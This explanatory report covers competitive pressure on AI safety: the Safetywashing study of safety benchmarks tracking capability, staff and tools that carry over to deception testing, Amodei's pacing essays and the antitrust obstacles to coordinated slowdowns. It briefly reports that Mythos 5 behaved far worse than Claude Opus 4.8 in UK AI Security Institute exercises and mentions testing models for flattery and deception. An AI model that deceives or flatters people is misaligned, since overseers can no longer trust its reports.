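Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. If customers can easily switch to whichever model is slightly better this month, a week's delay may hurt a developer more than in a market where customers stay with one supplier for years.

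### Safety scores that rise with ability

Companies can earn credit on some safety measures for work they would have done anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models scored better on safety benchmarks simply because they were more capable. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They combined 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills into one ability score. Then they ranked 26 chat models by ability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and minus 100% means it is reversed. If two rankings of four models differ only because two neighbors have swapped places, the correlation is 80%.

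Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with ability. Among the tests then used for alignment, the correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which an AI grades answers to 80 sets of questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Comparing these figures slightly exaggerates the problem, because the ability score combines 12 tests and is therefore less noisy than a single test. But MT-Bench results also had a 79.8% correlation with the computing power used in training, so a developer could expect to improve its "alignment" by training a larger model.

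A safety improvement can be real even if it correlates highly with gains in capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, though they could do more harm in the wrong hands. But competition already rewards gains in capability, so a company can point to a rising safety score without having spent anything on the dangers that competition leaves unaddressed.

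These figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, and some newer tests clearly measure something other than ability. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, for example, Mythos 5 behaved far worse than the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of safety benchmarks publish each benchmark's correlation with ability. This would help buyers recognize a score that mostly reflects general ability, although a low correlation wouldn't prove that the test measures anything important.

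### Tools and staff that could help with larger dangers

Work that a company does to please customers may also prepare it for dangers that customers ignore. Alignment windfalls depend on this overlap. A team that tests for flattery needs software to run thousands of conversations, a way to grade them, and people who can tell why a model misbehaved. It can use all of these to test for deception, and some of the staff can move to that work, as they did at Anthropic before the launch of Fable 5.

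The security incidents with Mythos 5 are a good test of this argument, because Anthropic already had extensive evaluations and experienced staff. These helped it find likely causes afterwards, but had not led it to look for the danger beforehand. Understanding a failure afterwards helps when the damage is small enough to recover from, but would come too late after a catastrophe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practices directly. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about this reason, and says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

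Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's influence, and he gives no examples or numbers that would let outsiders check his account. That influence also works only on practices that recruits, customers or journalists can see. He doesn't consider it sufficient, since the same essay calls for laws on testing, auditing and the speed of development.

### Why companies can't simply agree to wait

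Competition creates much of the cost of waiting. Suppose most of the $50 million in the first example would go to a rival that released its model on time. If both companies waited, each might lose only $8 million, less than the $10 million the check is worth to each of them. Both would benefit from an agreement to wait. But each would do even better by releasing on time while the other waited and taking its customers, so neither can safely rely on an informal promise.

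A binding agreement could solve that problem but might be illegal. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to compete less, and good motives are not always a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work, but the court did not accept that competition itself was the danger.

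AI companies already face a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published his first essay, which called for slower progress and asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold certain safety discussions. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded in agreement the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

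Public expressions of support may not amount to an agreement under antitrust law, and a complaint is only an allegation. But plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so even a modest chance of losing could discourage companies from discussing release dates. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing.

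For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of those who answered opposed a special exemption. The most common answer was that companies don't need one but would benefit from official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Another thought existing law could handle the matter but doubted that today's antitrust agencies would do it well. The Chamber published the answers without names and did not say how many people replied.

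The experts disagreed about whether safety can count in a company's favor. Some thought courts could use the rule of reason, under which they examine an agreement's actual effects on competition before deciding whether it is legal. One objected that this might lead courts to excuse a loss of competition because of an unrelated benefit, which the 1978 ruling arguably forbids. Another wanted the government to regulate AI in advance instead, because the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

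An exemption also has little political support. Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The concern is reasonable, since a joint slowdown could protect today's leaders from competitors that are catching up. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request a ruse.

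Companies can still cooperate in other ways. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. For instance, sharing a test for deception leaves each company free to decide when to release its model. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such work can make checks cheaper and better, but each company must still decide alone whether to spend the extra week.

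A law requiring every developer to do the check would remove the need for an agreement. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit don't object to companies asking for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But an American law might not bind a developer in China, and American companies would still worry about losing ground to it. Amodei therefore makes coordination with authoritarian governments a separate step in his plan, and acknowledges that their compliance would be hard to verify.
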